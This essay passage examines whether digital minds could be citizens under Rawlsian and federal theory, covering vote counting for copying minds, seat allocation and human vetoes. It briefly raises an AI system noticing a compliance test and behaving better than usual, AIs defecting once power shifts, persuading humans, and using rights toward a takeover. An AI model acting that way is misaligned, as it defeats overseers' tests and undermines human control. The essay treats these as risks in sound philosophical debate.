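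Understanding and applying a principle are cognitive skills, and Rawls did not require any particular experience to accompany them. Acting from a principle may be harder, since it seems to call for a sincere motive as well as the right behaviour. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reply that Rawls wanted to rule out citizens who comply only while it suits them and defect when the balance of power shifts. A sufficiently firm disposition to comply would also prevent such defection, and training might produce one in a system that feels nothing. Researchers could test for this disposition by putting the same system through many simulated votes, sometimes in the majority and sometimes in the minority, although the system might notice the test and behave better than usual. Humans in a mixed order would badly want a reliable test, because digital minds might begin as a minority and become a majority within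 a few years.

For the second power, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar imagine an artist who cares about the work but not at all about being happy. Rawls would have accepted the artist's aims as a view of the good, so an AI system could presumably have one too, such as learning as much as it can or helping people in need. A critic will object that nothing can go well or badly for a being without feelings. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar answer that philosophers disagree about whether well-being requires feeling, and that Rawls did not want a state to decide who is a citizen by taking sides in such disputes.

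This answer is most convincing to people who already share Rawls's view of the state. Others may find it hard to accept that 80 billion beings who feel nothing should outvote eight billion who can suffer. But a legislature that made sentience a condition of citizenship would need a test for it, and Howells-Whitaker and Lazar point out that humans cannot prove even their own sentience to every reasonable sceptic.

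Rawls treated the moral powers as a threshold, so citizens who pass it are equals even if some reason much better than others. A digital mind that thinks a thousand times faster than a human would therefore have one vote, like anybody else.

Bradley and Saad imagine Emma, a brain emulation who cannot vote, own property or choose to enter a binding contract. Her makers do not let her develop political opinions, because they fear angering users. Bradley and Saad find it plausible that this wrongs her, because rational agents with her abilities have a significant interest in having a say over the arrangements that affect them. The national argument appeals to the same interest, which does not depend on having a biological body.

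### Why human terms might not fit

A society that faced artificial persons could add a requirement of sentience to Rawls's test, abandon the test, admit them on the terms humans already have, or admit them and work out new terms. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reject simply admitting them on human terms because Rawls designed his principles for beings who are mortal, embodied and roughly equal in ability. An artificial person might copy itself, merge with its copies, return to an earlier saved state and live indefinitely. It would need hardware maintenance but not hospitals.

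Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also worry about what Rawls called the circumstances of justice, the conditions that give people a reason to cooperate on fair terms. Under these conditions, nobody is strong enough to dominate everyone else, and resources are scarce enough that people gain by working together. Digital persons might be able to cooperate with humans but have no need to. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar recall Aristotle's remark that gods do not need to live in the city.

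Most of these differences affect what a person needs but have little bearing on how much say that person should have. Someone who never falls ill has no claim to a hospital bed, but still has as good a claim to a vote as anyone else. Copying and merging are harder to deal with because they make it unclear how many votes there should be.

### Counting minds that copy and merge

Suppose a digital mind splits into a thousand copies on the morning of an election, gives each a different task and merges them again at night. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar doubt there is a clear answer to how many persons it has been. "One person, one vote" depends on each voter being a separate individual who remains the same individual from one election to the next, and human bodies have nearly always made that a safe assumption. In *When Counting Conscious Subjects*, Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025) argue that the number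 of conscious subjects need not be a determinate whole number, so an entity might be indeterminate between one subject and seventeen.

An electoral roll needs a whole number of voters on a fixed date, so a legislature would have to choose how to count digital persons. It could count running programs, for example, or separate sets of memories. Experts surveyed for *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) listed cases that would strain either rule, including parallel runs of one program, minds that merge or erase memories, and dormant copies that wake occasionally.

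National theory justifies a unit's seats by the number of persons in it. If that number is set by convention rather than fact, whoever chooses the convention also chooses how to distribute power, even if the convention is usable.

The problem would arise even before any digital mind could vote. If a country counted its digital residents when it distributed seats but let only humans vote, people near large data centres would gain extra representation. The three-fifths rule gave voters in slaveholding states this kind of advantage.

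### Copies and ballots

Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either modify one-person-one-vote democracy or regulate the creation of such minds. The law professor Ryan Calo, quoted in Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *robot rights rule* (2015), had already asked whether to take away the machine's "fundamental right to copy, or the deep, democratic right to participate". In The Boston Globe's *robots need civil rights too* (2017), Calo imagines an AI that makes ten million versions of itself every second and asks whether all of them should get a vote.

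Mild limits on voting and copying may not be enough. Eric Schwitzgebel, in *New in Draft*, considers a waiting period before new AI persons can vote. He thinks eighteen years would be excessive for minds that are already mature, while seven years, a typical wait for an immigrant seeking citizenship, could still lead to chaos after a few elections. He also considers limiting each AI person to one copy of itself a year, but at that rate a million would become 8.2 billion in 13 years.

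Shulman and Bostrom suggest that copies might have to share their creator's vote. If a mind made 999 copies of itself, each of the thousand would have a thousandth of a vote, so copying would not increase their combined voting power. This seems fair on the day of the copying, when all thousand have the same memories and opinions. Ten years later they may have different jobs, friends and politics, and the law binds each of them as fully as it binds someone with a whole vote. Unlike a child, who never chose to be born, each copy would remember deciding to copy itself, but that is a weak reason to give it a permanently smaller vote.

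The proposal also assumes that the creator has a vote to share. Shulman and Bostrom introduce it for humans who duplicate themselves. Caviola and Saad's experts expect companies to produce most early digital minds, and a company has no vote, so the rule would give those minds no vote either.

Regulating the creation of digital persons fits national theory better. A person barred from making a copy loses a freedom, but everyone who exists keeps an equal vote. Shulman and Bostrom mention issuing permits under a quota, or requiring the creator to post a bond large enough to meet the new mind's needs. Enforcement would be intrusive, because anyone with suitable hardware could break the rule in private. Bostrom and Shulman accept that society would need to monitor privately owned computers, perhaps with a digital inspector that reports any crime and then discards its memories of the inspection.

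They would also allow limits on the political power of copies that someone had mass-produced illegally, to reduce the incentive for the offence. Such limits penalize the copies for what their maker did, and are easier to defend for a few elections than for a copy's whole life.

### A chamber of 100 seats

Suppose a legislature has solved the counting problem, and its 100 seats represent 8 billion humans and 80 billion digital minds. The second column shows the same legislature after the digital population has grown a hundredfold.

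| | 80 billion digital minds | 8 trillion digital minds |
|---|---|---|
| Humans as a share of all persons | 9.1% | 0.1% |
| Human seats by population | 9 | 0 |
| Human seats with two equal units | 50 | 50 |
| One human's weight, with equal units | 10 digital minds | 1,000 digital minds |

The first case has the same ten-to-one ratio as Alexander Hamilton's example of Pennsylvania and Delaware, which is much smaller than the 69-to-1 ratio between California and Wyoming. People who accept the Senate as it stands could hardly reject an equal human share in the first case as too unequal.

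In the second case, allocating seats by population would give humans a tenth of a seat, which rounds to zero. Humans would be due one seat only if the chamber had about a thousand. Giving the units equal weight would avoid this, but each human would then have a thousand times the weight of a digital person, an inequality more than fourteen times as large as the Senate's.

If every digital mind copied itself once a year, the digital population would grow from 80 billion to 8 trillion in under seven years. A fixed share that negotiators chose because it looked reasonable at 80 billion could become indefensible after one or two elections.

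### Equality between two units

Giving fifty states equal votes stops any one from dominating the others and still lets a majority of states act. Delaware's two senators, out of a hundred, cannot stop a bill unless about half of the others join them. With only two units, equal votes give each a veto, because neither can pass a law if the other votes solidly against it.

With 50 seats for each group, humans can block a bill that every digital member supports only if all 50 human members vote no. If one changes sides, the bill passes, and Bostrom and Shulman think that powerful AIs might find humans easy to persuade. Requiring a majority within each group, as Cyprus did for tax laws, would make the veto more secure, because 25 human members could then block any bill. Those 25 would represent about 4.5 per cent of all persons in the first case and 0.05 per cent in the second.

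A veto favours whoever likes the existing law. If humans owned nearly all property at the founding, digital minds could not redistribute it without human agreement. If wages later collapsed and humans needed a new basic income, digital members could block it. Delay would also affect the two sides differently, since a mind that runs a thousand times faster than a human would experience a year's deadlock as a thousand years.

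Human federations give some evidence about unions of two communities. In *When Have Dyadic Federations Succeeded and When Have They Failed?*, Niessen, Reuchamps and colleagues (2020) compared all past and present democratic federations with two major communities. Those that broke apart did so at the very beginning. The risk of breakup was greatest when one community was richer and the two lived in clearly separate places. Proportional elections and national parties helped other federations survive.

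Humans and digital minds would probably begin with very unequal wealth. Whether they would live apart is less clear, since a data centre can stand next to a town. Parties that recruited both kinds of member might make votes that split along the human-digital line less common. But Niessen and colleagues studied only human communities, none of which could double its population in a year, as a digital community might.

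If every unit has the same number of seats, the veto also depends on how many units digital minds form:

| Digital units | Human seats out of 100 | Can humans block a bill alone? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | Yes |
| 2 | 33 | No |
| 4 | 20 | No |
| 10 | 9 | No |
| 49 | 2 | No |

Humans lose the veto once two digital units agree with each other. With ten digital units, humans hold nine seats, the same number they would get by population alongside 80 billion digital minds. With more than ten, humans would do better under national theory. Human negotiators who wanted equal units would therefore have to insist that digital minds were a single community, and digital minds who disagreed with each other about most things would have good reason to refuse.

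### A protected share or two separate orders

A single order could protect humans while giving them less than half the seats. If constitutional changes needed two-thirds of the votes, 34 seats out of 100 would be enough to block them, as 14 votes out of 58 were in the German Empire. Digital members would control ordinary legislation, and humans would rely on constitutional guarantees. Even this share would give each human about five times a digital person's weight in the first case and 515 times in the second.

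A better design would distribute all the seats by population and limit the human veto to bills that threaten human survival or property. On every other subject, a human would count for as much as a digital mind. Somebody would still have to decide which bills the veto covered, and a court with that job could widen or narrow the veto.

Andreas Føllesdal's thought experiment gives a reason to accept such a veto. A representative who did not know whether she was human or digital might want strong guarantees for humans even if the chance of being one was only one in a thousand, because a human who loses her food supply loses everything. (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar doubt that humans could imagine a digital person's position well enough to take part. An AI system trained on human writing might find the reverse easier.)

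The representative would also ask what resources the guarantees would require. Shulman and Bostrom suppose, as an illustration, that the energy one human needs for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. On that assumption, eight billion humans would use 12 times as much energy as 80 billion digital minds, but about an eighth as much as 8 trillion. Guarantees for humans would therefore be a heavy burden on a small digital population and a light one on a large one.

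In a single order, the majority would owe humans justification for its decisions as well as seats. Rawls held that citizens who use political power over one another must be able to justify it with reasons the others could reasonably accept. In *Moral Status and Political Membership*, Risse (2023) applies this idea, known as public reason, to a political order that humans share with superintelligences. Humans who lost a vote by 91 seats to nine could then demand an argument that did not assume digital interests came first, though they could not enforce the demand.

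Howells-Whitaker and Lazar raise the alternative of separate human and digital groups, related by something like Rawls's law of peoples, his account of fair terms between societies. Each group would have its own constitution, and agreements between them would cover shared matters. The main advantage is that humans would no longer need to know how many digital persons there were, since the digital group could give a thousand copies a thousand votes without reducing any human's say. Equal standing between the groups would also be easier to justify, since even Madison accepted equal votes where a government acts on states rather than individuals.

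But the two groups would draw on the same land and electricity, and many digital minds would work with humans. If a human and her digital business partner had a contract dispute, one of them would have to accept a judgment under laws made by a legislature in which they had no vote. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar ask whether a human could opt in to the digital constitution, or a digital person into the human one. If many did, the two orders would start to merge and the counting problem would return. Separation seems more realistic for digital populations far from Earth, and Bostrom and Shulman expect the overwhelming majority of future populations to be in outer space.

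A treaty also protects the weaker party only as long as the stronger party keeps it. Congress has overridden promises to Native nations by ordinary statute, and a digital order that had become more powerful than humanity could do the same. A protected share in a common legislature would be little safer if digital minds no longer needed human cooperation. Under either arrangement, humans would depend on digital persons' willingness to keep to fair terms after the balance of power had shifted, a disposition that Rawls's first moral power requires.

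### What human voters might grant

Humans would have to vote for any of this first. In February and March 2025, Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 experts, including philosophers, forecasters and AI researchers. They asked them to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040, and to predict public opinion ten years later. The median forecasts were that 30 per cent of citizens would support civil rights for digital minds, such as self-ownership, and that 50 per cent would support basic protection from harm. Only a tenth of the experts expected a majority to support civil rights.

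The question about civil rights did not single out voting, and support for voting rights could well be lower. Caviola and Saad also defined digital minds as having subjective experience, so the forecasts do not cover the persons Howells-Whitaker and Lazar describe, who lack it. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably includes too many people who consider digital minds likely or important.

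The same experts' median forecast was that, within five years of the first digital mind, digital minds would together have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans. If both forecasts are roughly right, a huge population of digital minds would be without votes well before any digital majority could win an election.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a case for letting digital people hold property, make contracts and sue humans who harm them. It also suggests a right to leave certain conditions permanently, which would forbid anyone to reload a saved copy that had objected to it. A legislature could grant most of these rights before deciding how many votes a thousand copies should have.

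*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that some rights could make a takeover easier by giving digital people more legitimate power. Property rights are the clearest example. Digital people who worked and saved much faster than humans might come to own most of the economy while humans still held every seat in the legislature. Those humans would then be taxing people who had no vote.
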